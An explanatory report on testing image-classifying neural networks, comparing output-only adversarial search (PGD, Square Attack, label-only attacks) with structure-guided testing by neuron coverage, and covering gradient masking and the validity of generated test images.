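# Why testing a neural network by its outputs alone misses errors, and what tests guided by its internal structure add

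## What it means to test a neural network

A neural network is a computer program that turns an input, such as a photograph, into an output, such as the name of the object in it, through a long chain of simple calculations. A training procedure sets the network's internal numbers, often millions of them, by making small corrections on examples with known answers, so nobody writes the rules for the conversion. Testing a network means running it on inputs and checking the outputs. In adversarial testing, the tester searches for inputs on which a trained network gives a wrong answer, so that its developers can repair it or decide where not to use it.

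A tester can guide that search using only the network's outputs, keeping whatever changes push them towards a mistake. A tester can also check which internal parts the tests have activated, and build further tests for the parts that have stayed inactive. Comparing the two approaches requires some terms, most of them from machine learning and some from ordinary software testing.

### Neurons, layers and class scores

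The *Certified Tester AI-Testing Syllabus* (2026), a training text from the International Software Testing Qualifications Board (ISTQB), describes the calculation done by a neuron, the basic unit of a network. The neuron multiplies each number it receives by a weight, adds up the products, adds its own constant (the bias) and applies a fixed formula, the activation function, to the sum. The result is the neuron's activation. One common activation function, the rectified linear unit (ReLU), leaves a positive sum unchanged and replaces a negative sum with zero: ReLU(z) = max(0, z).

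Neurons are arranged in layers. The input layer holds the raw data, for instance one number per pixel. Each hidden layer works on the activations of the layer before it. In a classifier, the output layer gives a number, called a class score, for each possible answer, and the class with the highest score is the network's answer. Networks vary widely in size. The fifteen that Pei, Cao and colleagues (2017) tested in *DeepXplore*, an early and influential study of structure-guided testing, ranged from 52 neurons for reading handwritten digits to 94,059 for sorting photographs.

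Training starts with small random weights. It then runs an example through the network, measures how far the output is from the known answer, and adjusts every weight slightly to shrink the gap. After many passes through the data, the weights hold whatever rules the network has learned.

### Decision boundaries and gradients

A toy network makes the remaining terms concrete. Suppose it receives two brightness readings from a car's camera, x₁ for the left half of the picture and x₂ for the right half, each between 0 and 1, and must tell whether the road bends left or right. It has two hidden neurons and two class scores:

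h₁ = ReLU(2x₁ − x₂)

h₂ = ReLU(x₁ + x₂ − 1.5)

score for left = h₁

score for right = 0.4 + 3h₂

For the readings 0.6 and 0.2, the first neuron's activation is 1.0. The second neuron's sum is −0.7, so its activation is zero. Left scores 1.0 and right scores 0.4, so the answer is left. The second neuron stays at zero unless the readings add up to more than 1.5, which happens only when the whole picture is very bright.

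The decision boundary is the set of inputs at which the two highest scores tie, so the slightest change can alter the answer. Where the second neuron outputs zero, the boundary in this example is the line 2x₁ − x₂ = 0.4. Where that neuron switches on, the boundary bends and follows another line, x₁ + 4x₂ = 4.1. Large ReLU networks have the same kind of boundary, but with many more bends and in a space with one dimension per pixel.

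The gradient of a score with respect to the input lists the rate at which the score changes when each input number rises a little. Near the readings x₁ = 0.6 and x₂ = 0.2, the lead of left over right is 2x₁ − x₂ − 0.4, so its gradient is (2, −1). A tester who wants to flip the answer therefore lowers x₁ and raises x₂ half as fast. At 0.3 and 0.35, left scores 0.25 and right scores 0.4, so the answer has changed to right.

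In a real network, a computer finds the gradient by applying the chain rule of calculus layer by layer, from a chosen neuron back to the input. The neuron can be in the output layer or anywhere inside the network. Training uses nearly the same computation but, as Pei and colleagues point out, it holds the input fixed and varies the weights, whereas the tester holds the weights fixed and varies the input.

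### What accuracy on held-out data leaves open

Developers usually judge a network by its accuracy, the share of examples it gets right, on data they kept out of training. They split their labelled examples into a training set, a validation set for choosing between versions of the network, and a test set that they leave alone until the end. This method is popular because the labels already exist and a network cannot score well merely by memorising its training examples. If future inputs resemble the test set, test accuracy is also a fair estimate of how often the network will be right.

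A network's test accuracy is an average over the inputs in its test set. One of the digit readers in *DeepXplore* got 98.96% of 10,000 test images right, which means about 104 wrong answers. The percentage doesn't show whether those errors have one cause or many, or how the network performs under conditions the test set lacks. A condition that occurs once in 100,000 inputs will be absent from a random sample of 10,000 about nine times in ten. *DeepXplore* cites the crash of a Tesla on autopilot into a trailer that the system had failed to recognise as an obstacle. The trailer was white against a brightly lit sky, and according to the paper, such cases were not in the company's test set.

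They also measured the neuron coverage of held-out test sets, meaning the share of a network's neurons whose activation exceeds a threshold on at least one test input. All 10,000 digit images together activated 57.7%, 76.4% and 83.6% of the neurons in three digit-recognition networks. The complete test set for their detectors of malicious PDF files activated 100%, so held-out data can activate every neuron. An inactive neuron also doesn't prove that the network has an error.

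### The oracle problem

Testing a network beyond the held-out set requires new inputs, which come without correct answers. Testers call the source of correct answers the oracle. For ordinary software, the specification often serves as the oracle. An accountant, for example, can work out what a payroll program should print. But developers tend to use networks for tasks where nobody could write such a specification. In *Software and systems engineering*, a 2020 guideline on testing AI-based systems, the international standards bodies ISO and IEC rank this lack of an oracle, known as the oracle problem, as the main challenge.

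Labeling new inputs by hand can take a lot of work. Pei and colleagues give the example of a network that flags malicious programs. Even a security professional will struggle to tell whether a file is malicious without running it, and running it safely in an isolated environment takes too much time and computing power to do for large numbers of files. Labeling can also be hard because the correct answer is unclear. ISTQB lists requirements that are incomplete or still changing, and tasks such as those of a virtual assistant, where users disagree about what a good answer is.

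The oracle problem has only partial workarounds. The most common is to slightly change an existing input with a known label, called a seed, and assume that the label still holds. Metamorphic testing checks a relation between outputs instead of the outputs themselves, for example that dimming a road picture slightly should not reverse the steering. Another option is to run several networks built for the same task and treat disagreement as a sign of error, but this misses mistakes that all of them make. *Probabilistic Modelling of Operational Design Domains* (2026) still lists the oracle problem, along with the lack of a reliable rule for when to stop testing, among the major limitations of applying traditional software testing to machine learning.

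### Failures and faults

A failure is one wrong output. A fault is the underlying cause, and a single fault can produce any number of failures. According to ISTQB's introductory text on software testing, *CTFL Syllabus v4.0.1* (2024), a person's mistake puts a fault into the program, which may lead to failures. Some faults cause a failure every time the faulty code runs, some only in special circumstances, and some never. Khlaaf (2023), in *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems*, warns that "error", "fault" and "failure" change meaning from one standard to another.

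In a program, a programmer can usually find the faulty line. Suppose that the toy network labels very bright pictures of left-hand bends "right" because the second neuron adds too much to that score. Each of these pictures is a separate failure, and the weight of 3 is the fault that causes them all. The cause is harder to find in a network with 94,059 neurons. A single misclassified input is also not enough to show that a classifier's program has a bug, because, as *Fault Localization in Deep Learning-based Software* (2024) points out, a classifier works statistically and cannot guarantee 100% accuracy.

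Still, counting failures alone misleads, because thousands of failures can have one cause. Aghababaeyan, Abdellatif and colleagues (2021), in *Black-Box Testing of Deep Neural Networks through Test Case Diversity*, tried to estimate the number of faults by grouping similar failures. They used a separate network to describe the visual features of every image that the tested network had misclassified. A clustering algorithm then grouped the images by these features, their true class and the network's wrong answer. For a digit reader with 1,215 misclassified test images and 8,055 misclassified training images, the procedure gave 85 groups, each of which they treated as one fault.

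To check that the failures in a group share a cause, the researchers retrained a network on its original data plus 85% of the images in one group, then tested it on the remaining 15%, all of which the original network had got wrong. They repeated this for the ten largest groups in each of two networks. In one network, accuracy on the held-back images rose to 67% on average, against 28% on images from the other groups. In the second, the figures were 69% and 30%. The groups therefore seem to follow real causes, but only loosely, since retraining on one group also fixed more than a quarter of the failures in the others. The number of groups also depends on the settings of the clustering algorithm. An estimate of 85 faults is useful for comparing two sets of tests on the same network, but it is much less firm than a count of bugs in a program.

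### Why code coverage reveals so little about a network

Software engineers have long measured how much of a program their tests execute. Statement coverage is the share of a program's executable statements that a test suite (the whole set of test inputs) has executed. Branch coverage is the same measure for the paths leading out of each decision, such as the "yes" and "no" of an if-statement. Full coverage does not prove a program correct. ISTQB gives the example of a division that fails only when the denominator is zero, where a test can execute the line with another value and miss the fault. Low coverage is more informative, because tests cannot have revealed a fault in a line they never executed.

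Pei and colleagues give the example of a program that misbehaves for exactly one input, the hexadecimal number 0xdeadbeef. If inputs are 32 bits long, a random test has about one chance in 4.3 billion of using that number. A coverage tool would show at once that no test had entered the branch that handles it.

Code coverage gives almost no information about how well a network has been tested, because practically every input runs all of the network's code, which multiplies, adds and applies the activation function. The toy network computes the same four formulas for a dim picture and a dazzling one. Its rule, roughly "in very bright light, favour right", is stored in the weights 1, 1 and 3 and the bias −1.5 rather than in an if-statement. *DeepXplore* reports that ten randomly chosen test inputs per network gave 100% line coverage of the Python code for all fifteen networks, but neuron coverage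 between 0.3% and 33.1%. The neuron figures depend on the chosen threshold, 0.75 on a scale from 0 to 1, and would rise with a lower one. Line coverage does not depend on the threshold, and since ten arbitrary inputs already bring it to 100%, more inputs cannot raise it.

### What the tester can see and what steers the search

Writers on testing sort methods into "black-box" and "white-box", but the terms have at least two meanings. ISTQB defines them by the basis for designing the tests, which is the specified behaviour for black-box techniques and the internal structure for white-box ones. Electropedia, the International Electrotechnical Commission's online vocabulary, adds that white-box testing aims at a defined level of coverage of that structure. Security researchers define the terms by what an attacker knows. In its taxonomy of attacks on machine learning, the US standards institute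 NIST (2025) uses "white-box" for full knowledge of the system, including its training data and architecture, "black-box" for little or no knowledge, and "gray-box" for anything between. NIST's glossary entry *White Box Testing* lists a definition of each kind.

Papers use "black-box" in different senses. Aghababaeyan and colleagues call their measures black-box partly because computing them does not require running the network under test. *Coverage-Guided Testing for Deep Learning Models* (Guo, Tao and colleagues, 2025), a survey of 89 papers, uses "black-box nature" to mean that networks in general are opaque to any observer.

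Methods for testing a neural network differ in what the tester can access and, separately, in what guides the search for tests. With query-only access, the tester can only submit inputs and see outputs. With white-box access, the tester can also read the weights, activations and gradients. In this report, output-only testing means generating and judging tests by the network's outputs, without regard to which internal parts they exercise. Structure-guided testing aims to exercise certain internal parts, such as neurons that no previous test has activated.

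The two questions have different answers for the standard attack on an image classifier, which follows the gradient of the output error. The attacker needs the weights to compute that gradient, so security researchers call the attack white-box. But the attacker is only looking for a wrong output, regardless of which neurons take part, so the attack is still output-only testing.

In the toy network, following the output gradient from the readings 0.6 and 0.2 led to a changed answer at 0.3 and 0.35, but the second neuron stayed at zero throughout. That neuron also had no influence on the route, because a ReLU neuron with a negative sum has slope zero, so its weights drop out of the gradient. A structure-guided tester would notice the idle neuron and take the gradient of its sum before the ReLU, x₁ + x₂ − 1.5. That gradient is (1, 1), so raising both readings moves the neuron toward activation.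 At 1.0 and 0.9 the neuron is active and the network scores right above left, 1.6 to 1.1, which reveals the error in bright light. This example was built with an error that appears when the idle neuron activates, and in a real network there may be no such error.

A tester with white-box access can run either kind of search, but one who can only query the network cannot see which neurons an input activates and so has no direct way to target them. Aghababaeyan and colleagues note that testers often cannot access the internals of proprietary networks supplied by third parties.

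## How tests are generated from a network's outputs, and why they stay close to known inputs

An adversarial example is an input that someone has changed slightly, often too slightly for a person to notice, so that a network gets it wrong. Searching for adversarial examples is a widely used way to test image classifiers by their outputs alone. The search follows the gradient of the output, as it did when it turned a "left" into a "right" in the toy network, but with an image the tester can change hundreds or thousands of numbers instead of two.

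### The search loop

The tester starts from a seed, usually a labelled image that the network classifies correctly. The tester also needs an error measure, a single number that rises as the output gets worse. A common choice is the cross-entropy loss, which is minus the natural logarithm of the probability that the network gives to the correct class. The loss is 0.11 when the probability is 0.9, and 2.3 when it is 0.1.

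The tester then changes the image slightly in a direction that raises the loss. If the image now differs from the seed by more than the perturbation budget, the largest change the tester allows, the tester replaces it with the nearest image within the budget, an operation called projection. The tester repeats these steps until the network's answer changes or a fixed number of steps has passed.

With white-box access, the tester can take the direction from the gradient of the loss with respect to the input. The standard method is projected gradient descent (PGD). Zou, Singelée and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning Disrupts Gradient-Based Adversarial Optimization*, give a general formula, which takes this form when the budget limits each pixel separately:

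xₜ₊₁ = Π( xₜ + α · sign(∇ₓL(xₜ, y)) )

Here xₜ is the image after t steps, y is the correct label, L is the loss and ∇ₓL is its gradient with respect to the image. The sign function turns each entry of the gradient into +1 or −1, so every pixel moves by the same amount, the step size α. If the budget is ε per pixel, the projection Π takes any pixel that has moved further than ε from its value in the seed and moves it back to the nearest value within the budget. Although the method's name includes "descent", its steps are chosen to increase the loss.

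In the toy network, the search starts at readings of 0.6 and 0.2, with a budget of 0.25 per reading and a step size of 0.1. The loss rises as left's lead over right shrinks, and the gradient of that lead is (2, −1), so each step lowers x₁ by 0.1 and raises x₂ by 0.1. After one step, left scores 0.7 and right scores 0.4. After two steps, both readings are 0.4 and the scores tie. The third step reaches 0.3 and 0.5, which exceeds the budget, so projection moves the readings back to 0.35 and 0.45. Left now scores 0.25 and right scores 0.4, so the answer has changed. With a budget of 0.15, the search would have ended at 0.45 and 0.35, with left still ahead, 0.55 to 0.4.

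Some methods set no fixed limit on how much an input can change. In *Is Neuron Coverage a Meaningful Measure for Testing Deep Neural Networks?*, Harel-Canada, Wang and colleagues (2020) generated tests with PGD and with the Carlini–Wagner attack, which minimises the sum of an error term and the size of the change. Carlini–Wagner therefore looks for a small change that causes an error, whereas PGD looks for the worst result within a given limit.

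### Why small changes are enough

A linear example shows how a barely visible change can have a large effect. Suppose a score is a weighted sum of the 784 pixels of a 28 by 28 greyscale image, every weight is either 0.01 or −0.01, and each pixel may move by 0.1 on a scale from 0 to 1. The tester raises the pixels with positive weights and lowers the others. Each pixel then adds 0.01 × 0.1 = 0.001 to the score, and together they add 0.784. Random changes of the same size mostly cancel out and typically shift the score by about 0.001 × √784 = 0.028, so a tester who tried only random noise would find the score very stable. The directed change is 28 times as effective, and this ratio grows with the number of pixels.

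A real network is only roughly linear over short distances, so PGD computes a new gradient after every step. Gonçalves, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Adversarial Robustness via Activation Amplification and Attenuation*, measured the effect of extra steps on ResNet-18, a common 18-layer image classifier. They had trained it on CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs in ten classes, using adversarial training, which means training on adversarial examples. The network classified 85.0% of unchanged test images correctly. Its accuracy under attack, usually called robust accuracy, was 57.0% for a single-step attack, 49.1% for twenty steps of PGD and 47.5% for a hundred steps, all with the same budget.

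### Searching with queries alone

A tester with query-only access cannot compute the gradient, but can estimate it. The tester raises one pixel by a small amount h and records the loss, lowers the same pixel by h and records the loss again, then divides the difference by 2h:

gⱼ = ( L(x + h·eⱼ) − L(x − h·eⱼ) ) / 2h

The symbol eⱼ means that only pixel j changes. This formula is called the central difference. In the toy network, raising x₁ from 0.6 to 0.61 makes left lead by 0.62, and lowering it to 0.59 makes left lead by 0.58. Dividing the difference in leads, 0.04, by the difference in x₁, 0.02, gives 2, the exact slope. The search can then continue as PGD does, using estimated slopes instead of the gradient.

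The drawback is that each pixel needs two queries, so a 784-pixel image needs 1,568 queries per step. A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels contains 150,528 numbers and needs 301,056 queries per step, or about three million for a ten-step search from one seed. With white-box access, one backward pass through the network gives all 150,528 slopes. ZOO is a well-known attack that estimates gradients from output differences. *Beyond Gradient-Based Attacks* (2026) describes a version of it that uses forward differences. The tester only raises each pixel and compares the result with the loss of the unchanged image. This nearly halves the number of queries, to 150,529 per step, which is still far too many for most purposes.

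Random search does not use slopes. The best-known example is Square Attack, which Acharya, Barnett and colleagues (2026) describe step by step in *Black-Box Adversarial Example Attacks on Machine Learning based Election Systems*. The tester first adds or subtracts the full budget ε in random stripes across the image. In each round, the tester picks a random square, resets its change to a new random choice of +ε or −ε, and queries the network. The tester keeps the new square only if it shrinks the margin between the correct class and its strongest rival. The squares get smaller as the search goes on. Each round takes one query, and *A Comparative Study of Adversarial Robustness in CNN and CNN-ANFIS Architectures* (2026) allows 1,000 queries per image, fewer than one central-difference step needs on a 784-pixel image.

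Square Attack needs the class probabilities. Some systems return only the winning class, which usually stays the same after a tiny change to one pixel. Label-only attacks instead look for the decision boundary. They test larger changes until the class switches, then search for a point on the boundary closer to the seed.

Acharya and colleagues tried both types on networks that decide whether a voter has filled in a bubble on a ballot. Their largest classifier got 99.6% of validation images right. When each pixel could change by up to 16 of the 255 brightness steps in a digital image, Square Attack lowered its accuracy to 50.0%. Two label-only attacks, RayS and ADBA, lowered it to 49.8% and 49.4%, so withholding the probabilities did not protect this classifier.

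Testers who can only query the target network can also train a substitute on its answers, run PGD on the substitute, whose weights they know, and submit the resulting images to the target. This transfer attack relies on networks for the same task making some of the same mistakes. On the same ballot classifier, a transfer attack with the same per-pixel budget left accuracy at 100%.

### Why testers keep the changes tiny

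Testers set a perturbation budget because of the oracle problem. They assume that the changed image keeps the seed's label, which is safe only when the change is too small to alter what a person sees. This assumption is called label preservation. *RobustBlack* (Djilani, Ghamizi and Cordy, 2024), a benchmark of query-only and transfer attacks, includes it in the definition of an attack, which allows only changes that preserve the true label.

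Larger changes to the inputs would need a person to check the results, as Pei and colleagues point out. Gonçalves and colleagues trained their networks for 100 passes through the data and generated adversarial examples throughout. For the 50,000 training images of CIFAR-10, that comes to about five million new images for a single network, too many for a person to check. This kind of training is practical because the new images keep the labels of the originals.

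Researchers choose the size of the budget by convention and by eye, because the mathematics does not determine it. Gonçalves and colleagues used 8/255 per pixel for CIFAR-10, a common choice. RobustBench, a public ranking of image classifiers by robust accuracy, uses 4/255 for ImageNet, a much larger collection of photographs. Harel-Canada and colleagues allowed 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3 on a scale from 0 to 1, where 0.3 is about 76 of 255 brightness steps. Zou and colleagues limited the overall change, the square root of the sum of all squared pixel changes, to 7.0. Spread evenly over a CIFAR-10 image, that is about 32 brightness steps per color value, four times the usual limit, though they describe the changes as imperceptible. How often such changes preserve the label can be measured separately.

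### What a small budget puts out of reach

A budget limits how far a search can move from a seed, so the search can find only errors within that distance. In the toy network, the seed's readings of 0.6 and 0.2 add up to 0.8. With a budget of 0.25 per reading, the sum can rise to at most 1.3, but the second neuron activates only above 1.5. Within this budget, no attack from this seed can reach the error in bright light, whether it uses gradients, differences or random squares.

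A better seed helps only partly. From readings of 0.8 and 0.6, the budget allows a change to 0.8 and 0.85, where the network wrongly answers "right". But PGD lowers x₁ and raises x₂ by equal amounts, so their sum stays at 1.4. The search stops at the ordinary boundary between left and right, and the second neuron never activates.

In larger networks, the region that tests can reach is a tiny part of the input space. For a 784-pixel image and a budget of 0.1, each pixel can range over at most a fifth of its scale, so the images around one seed fill at most 0.2⁷⁸⁴ of the space, or about 1 part in 10⁵⁴⁸. Ten thousand seeds hardly change that. This figure overstates how much the tests miss, because almost all of the remaining space is static that no camera would record.

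The more serious loss is that a limit on pixel changes excludes images people would recognise at once. A limit of 8/255 rules out darkening a photograph by 10%, because that changes every pixel brighter than 80 on the 0 to 255 scale by more than 8 steps. Moving a handwritten digit one pixel to the side changes the pixels along its edges by almost the full scale. Neither change affects the correct label. Pei and colleagues found a steering network that correctly turned left for one road picture but turned right, into the guardrail, for a slightly darker version.

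The errors these tests can find therefore depend heavily on the choice of seeds. If the seeds lack a condition, such as a white trailer against a bright sky, tiny changes to the seed images will not create it. Pei and colleagues reported that adversarial images activated only 52.3% of neurons.

### How much query-only attacks overstate robustness

Robust accuracy measured by an attack is always an upper limit, because the attack may miss adversarial examples. A weak attack makes a network look more robust than it is. Djilani and colleagues note that computing exact robust accuracy is generally infeasible. To find out how much query-only attacks overstate robustness, researchers run them and gradient attacks on the same classifiers with the same budget.

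The usual benchmark is AutoAttack, which combines three gradient attacks with Square Attack and counts an image as broken if any of the four succeeds. It therefore always does at least as well as Square Attack alone, and only the size of the difference is informative. In December 2024, Djilani and colleagues ran both attacks, with a budget of 4/255, on adversarially trained ImageNet classifiers. The table gives the share of images on which each attack changed the network's answer, for seven of these classifiers.

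| Classifier | AutoAttack | Square Attack | Square as a share of AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 50.53% | 20.58% | 41% |
| ResNet-50 | 43.84% | 16.05% | 37% |
| WideResNet-50-2 | 42.87% | 15.09% | 35% |
| ConvNeXt-B | 28.01% | 8.9% | 32% |
| Swin-B | 27.14% | 8.71% | 32% |
| ConvNeXt-L | 25.95% | 8.56% | 33% |
| Swin-L | 25.98% | 8.65% | 33% |

A tester using only queries would have concluded that the ResNet-50 kept its answer on 84% of images, when the true figure is at most 56%. Across the seven networks, testing with Square Attack overstated robustness by 17 to 30 percentage points. SignFlip, a label-only attack, did much worse than Square Attack, changing the answer on 4.29% of images for the ResNet-50 and 1.65% for the Swin-L. On the ballot classifier, label-only attacks did as well as Square Attack, but that classifier had only two classes and, unlike these networks, no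 adversarial training, and the budget was four times as large.

*Neither Adversarial Training Nor Purification* (2026) reports a smaller gap of about five points. A CIFAR-10 classifier kept 81.81% accuracy under Square Attack and 76.63% under a version of AutoAttack for networks with random elements. When Gonçalves and colleagues ran AutoAttack's four attacks separately on their ResNet-18, Square Attack reduced accuracy the least.

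Across these classifiers the overstatement ranged from about 5 to 30 points, so a tester cannot subtract a standard correction from a query-only result. The overstatement must be small when a network is so fragile that any attack succeeds. It can be larger when a network resists random changes but is still vulnerable to changes in a direction that the gradient reveals.

Weak gradient attacks also overstate robustness. *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization* (2026) lists the accuracy of ImageNet classifiers from RobustBench under 100-step PGD and AutoAttack. For eleven of them, accuracy was 2.3 to 6.0 points higher under PGD. The gap for Square Attack was much larger, at 17 to 30 points, but that comparison covered different networks.

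### How masked gradients distort the comparison

All of these comparisons assume that the gradient points towards errors. This assumption fails when a network's gradient is masked or obfuscated, meaning that it is zero, very small or misleading. PGD then does not find adversarial examples even though they exist nearby.

Masking can arise by accident. In *Busting the Paper Ballot*, Mahmood, Verma and colleagues (2025) attacked ballot classifiers that had no defence. On three of them, PGD and similar attacks failed on some images even with no limit on how much they could change the pixels. This cannot reflect real robustness, because unlimited changes can turn a blank bubble into a filled one. The researchers traced the failure to numerical instability, which made the computed gradients zero.

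Rounding is one way PGD can lose the gradient it follows. The gradient of the cross-entropy loss is proportional to 1 − p, where p is the probability the network gives the correct class. If there are two classes and the correct one's raw score is 20 higher, 1 − p is about 0.000000002. A computer that stores p as a 32-bit number rounds it to exactly 1, so the gradient becomes zero. Mahmood and colleagues fixed this with a loss based on the difference between the raw class scores.

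Other cases come from the design of the network. *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (Wang, 2026) describes two problems in a classifier that makes a hard choice between classes partway through its calculation. A hard choice has no useful slope, so the software substitutes an approximate gradient, which may point the wrong way. A tiny change to the input can also flip the choice, so the network's output jumps and the gradient from the previous step no longer applies.

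Zou and colleagues demonstrated masking by comparing two networks of the same design. They trained one in the usual way and the other by reinforcement learning, in which the network guesses a label and earns a reward if the guess is right. Adversarial examples that PGD made from the second network left its accuracy at 48.84%. Examples made from the ordinary network, with the same budget, cut the second network's accuracy to 8.29%. The second network therefore had errors that PGD missed when it used that network's own gradients. In the ordinary network, successive gradients pointed in similar directions, with a cosine similarity of about 0.8. In the second network, the similarity was about −0.2, so each step partly undid the one before it.

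Such cases have misled many researchers. According to *Robust Deep Prototype Classifiers via Lipschitz Training* (2026), Croce and Hein re-tested 49 published defences with AutoAttack in 2020 and found lower robust accuracy than the original papers reported for all but one. The drop was more than 10 points for 13 defences and more than 30 points for eight.

Masking can also weaken query-only attacks. If the network's output is flat around the seed, output differences give the attack no more guidance than gradients do. *Beyond Gradient-Based Attacks* shows this with decision-tree models, whose output is constant over whole regions. On these models, ZOO's gradient estimates were close to zero and its steps amounted to random noise. Square Attack makes larger jumps and may get past a flat area, but it keeps a change only when the score improves, so it can stall if the system rounds its probabilities.

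Query-only attacks usually achieve less than gradient attacks on conventional networks. On some networks, however, masking hinders only the gradient attack, and the query-only attack achieves more. *Keep It Real* (2025) describes a defence that compresses and reconstructs each image before classifying it. The defence held up well against attacks that used gradients computed through it, but its accuracy collapsed under attacks that did not use those gradients. Wang therefore adds Square Attack, which is query-only, to the evaluation.

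Researchers have turned these patterns into checks. Gonçalves and colleagues test whether accuracy falls as the attacker takes more steps, whether it falls towards zero as the budget grows, and whether gradient attacks beat query-only attacks. *DRIFT* (2025) checks the gradient more directly. It compares the slope that the gradient predicts along ten random directions per image with the slope measured from outputs by central differences. On an ImageNet classifier, the two slopes agreed closely.

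Passing such checks does not prove that the attacks found every error. For the CIFAR-10 classifier with random elements, the gradient attack was stronger than Square Attack, as expected, reducing accuracy to 76.63% compared with 81.81%. But adversarial examples transferred from another network lowered accuracy further, so even the gradient attack's result had overstated the classifier's robustness.

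## Generated inputs that are unrealistic or wrongly labelled

Changes that exceed a small perturbation budget can expose errors further from known inputs, but they bring back the oracle problem. A heavily altered picture of a 5 may no longer show a digit, or it may show a clear 6. In the second case, the answer "6" is correct, but a program that compares it with the seed's label counts it as a failure.

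### Validity, realism and label preservation

*When and Why Test Generators for Deep Learning Produce Invalid Inputs* (Riccio and Tonella, 2022) defines an input as valid if a person can confidently give it one of the task's labels. A photograph of a car is therefore an invalid input for an animal classifier.

A valid test input need not look realistic or keep the label of the seed it was generated from. A digitally altered photograph of a dog may look quite unnatural and still plainly show a dog, so an animal classifier ought to get it right. A 5 redrawn until it reads as a 6 is also a valid input, and it may look entirely real, but the seed's label no longer fits it. An unrealistic image that keeps its label can still expose an error, though perhaps one that no real photograph would trigger. An invalid or wrongly labelled image produces a false failure.

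### Why a network answers when the input is meaningless

Ordinary programs often check their inputs. A function that computes the square root of a positive number, for example, should raise an error when it receives a negative one. *Distribution-Aware Testing of Neural Networks Using Generative Models* (Dola, Dwyer and Soffa, 2021) describes such a program as having separate parts for checking the input, doing the work and handling errors. Classifiers are rarely divided this way. They pass any array of the right size through the same neurons and output the class with the highest score. A digit classifier usually has no "not a digit" class, so it labels every such array as a digit.

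The toy network gives an answer even when the picture shows no road. If the driver leaves the lens cap on, both readings are 0, left scores 0 and right scores 0.4, so the answer is "right". If a fault turns the whole frame white, both readings are 1, left scores 1.0 and right scores 1.9, so the answer is again "right". The white frame also activates both hidden neurons, so a tester who looked only at neuron coverage would rate it an excellent test.

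### Three ways of making new inputs

Some generators change the pixels of a seed. *DeepXplore*'s generator brightens or darkens the whole image, covers part of it with a small patch, or changes the pixels in random squares. DLFuzz, a later tool, adds faint noise. Like the attacks described earlier, these generators depend on the tester's seeds. Riccio and Tonella found that they can also damage the image. The two tools either set no limit on the total change or limit only each step, so small changes can add up. *DeepXplore*'s lighting change turned some digits almost completely white or black.

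Both tools are structure-guided because they search for wrong answers and higher neuron coverage at the same time. But they change pixels, so their images can be unrealistic or wrongly labelled, just like images from output-only tools.

Other generators work in the latent space of a generative model. In a variational autoencoder, an encoder network compresses an image into a much shorter list of numbers, the latent vector, and a decoder network turns the vector back into an image. A generative adversarial network (GAN) trains one network to draw images that a second network can't tell from real ones. Changing a latent vector can alter the slant of a digit or the colour of a wall, and the result may lie far from every image in the dataset. Sinvad, one such tool, adds a random number to a single entry of the latent vector. Nothing marks the place in latent space where a 5 turns into a 6, so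 a changed image may keep a label that no longer fits. A decoder can also draw a convincing texture that forms no object.

A third approach edits a parametric description of the object. DeepJanus, which Riccio and Tonella built earlier, converts a handwritten digit into curves with control points, moves the points, and draws the digit again. This approach can produce new shapes that still look like pen strokes, but it needs a good description of the object. The researchers found no such description for ImageNet's photographs, and on photographs of house numbers the same curves produced black-and-white outlines quite unlike the originals.

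### How automated validators work

A test generator can produce millions of images, but people can judge only a few hundred, so the rest need automated validators. These usually rely on an autoencoder trained on the same images as the network under test. The autoencoder compresses each new image and then rebuilds it. It rebuilds images like its training data well and others badly, so a large reconstruction error (the difference between an image and its rebuilt version) suggests that the image is invalid. The validator rejects every image whose error exceeds a threshold.

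SelfOracle sets this threshold from normal images alone. It fits a gamma distribution, a smooth curve that can have a long right-hand tail, to the reconstruction errors of the training images. The tester then sets the threshold at the error that only a chosen share of normal images should exceed. Riccio and Tonella used a share of 0.01%, so the validator should wrongly reject about one normal image in 10,000.

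The validator built by Dola and colleagues, later named DAIV, also needs images from outside the task. Its decoder gives a mean and a spread for every pixel, from which the validator computes how probable the original image is. For MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits, the researchers used photographs of clothes as the invalid set. For SVHN, a set of house-number photographs, they used CIFAR-10. They tried many thresholds and kept the one with the highest F-measure, which combines precision P (the share of flagged images that deserve the flag) with recall R (the share of images deserving the flag that get it):

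F = 2PR / (P + R)

The best thresholds gave scores of 0.99 for MNIST and 0.94 for SVHN. These scores show that the validator can separate digits from shirts, but a generator mostly produces damaged or ambiguous digits, which are much harder to separate from good ones.

### What people made of the generated images

Riccio and Tonella compared both validators with human judgement. They used five generators on MNIST and SVHN, with 100 images per generator for each dataset, and four of the five on ImageNet, with 20 images per generator. The seeds were all 5s for MNIST and SVHN and all pizzas for ImageNet. The network under test gave every generated image a different label from its seed's. One of the generators, Feature Perturbations, changes the early layers of a generative model.

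The researchers recruited 220 people through a crowdsourcing site and showed each image to two of them. Each person chose a class for the image or answered that it did not belong to the task. The researchers discarded images when the two people disagreed about whether they were valid. The table gives the percentage of the remaining images that people found valid, and the percentage of valid images that still had the seed's label.

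| Generator | What it changes | MNIST: valid | MNIST: label kept | SVHN: valid | SVHN: label kept | ImageNet: valid | ImageNet: label kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *DeepXplore* | pixels | 81 | 92 | 77 | 79 | 90 | 94 |
| DLFuzz | pixels | 100 | 99 | 96 | 50 | 100 | 95 |
| Sinvad | latent vector | 100 | 58 | 90 | 9 | 60 | 83 |
| Feature Perturbations | generator's early layers | 99 | 54 | 81 | 46 | 100 | 100 |
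| DeepJanus | curves | 100 | 93 | 61 | 9 | – | – |

Most images were valid, but many had changed class. On SVHN, only 38% of the valid images kept their label on average. Sinvad's house numbers are the most striking case. Assessors agreed on whether 74 of its 100 images were valid and judged 67 of those 74 valid, but at most about six still showed a 5. The other valid images looked like real house numbers with a different digit, so the network may well have read them correctly, though a count of failures would have included all 100 images.

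Part of the loss on SVHN may come from its small, blurred photographs. Pairs of assessors disagreed about the validity of roughly a quarter to a third of the images. DLFuzz's faint noise seems unlikely to turn half of the 5s into other digits, so some of them were probably already hard to read. The ImageNet figures are also weak evidence, because they come from only 20 pizza images per generator, and for Sinvad from the ten that assessors agreed about.

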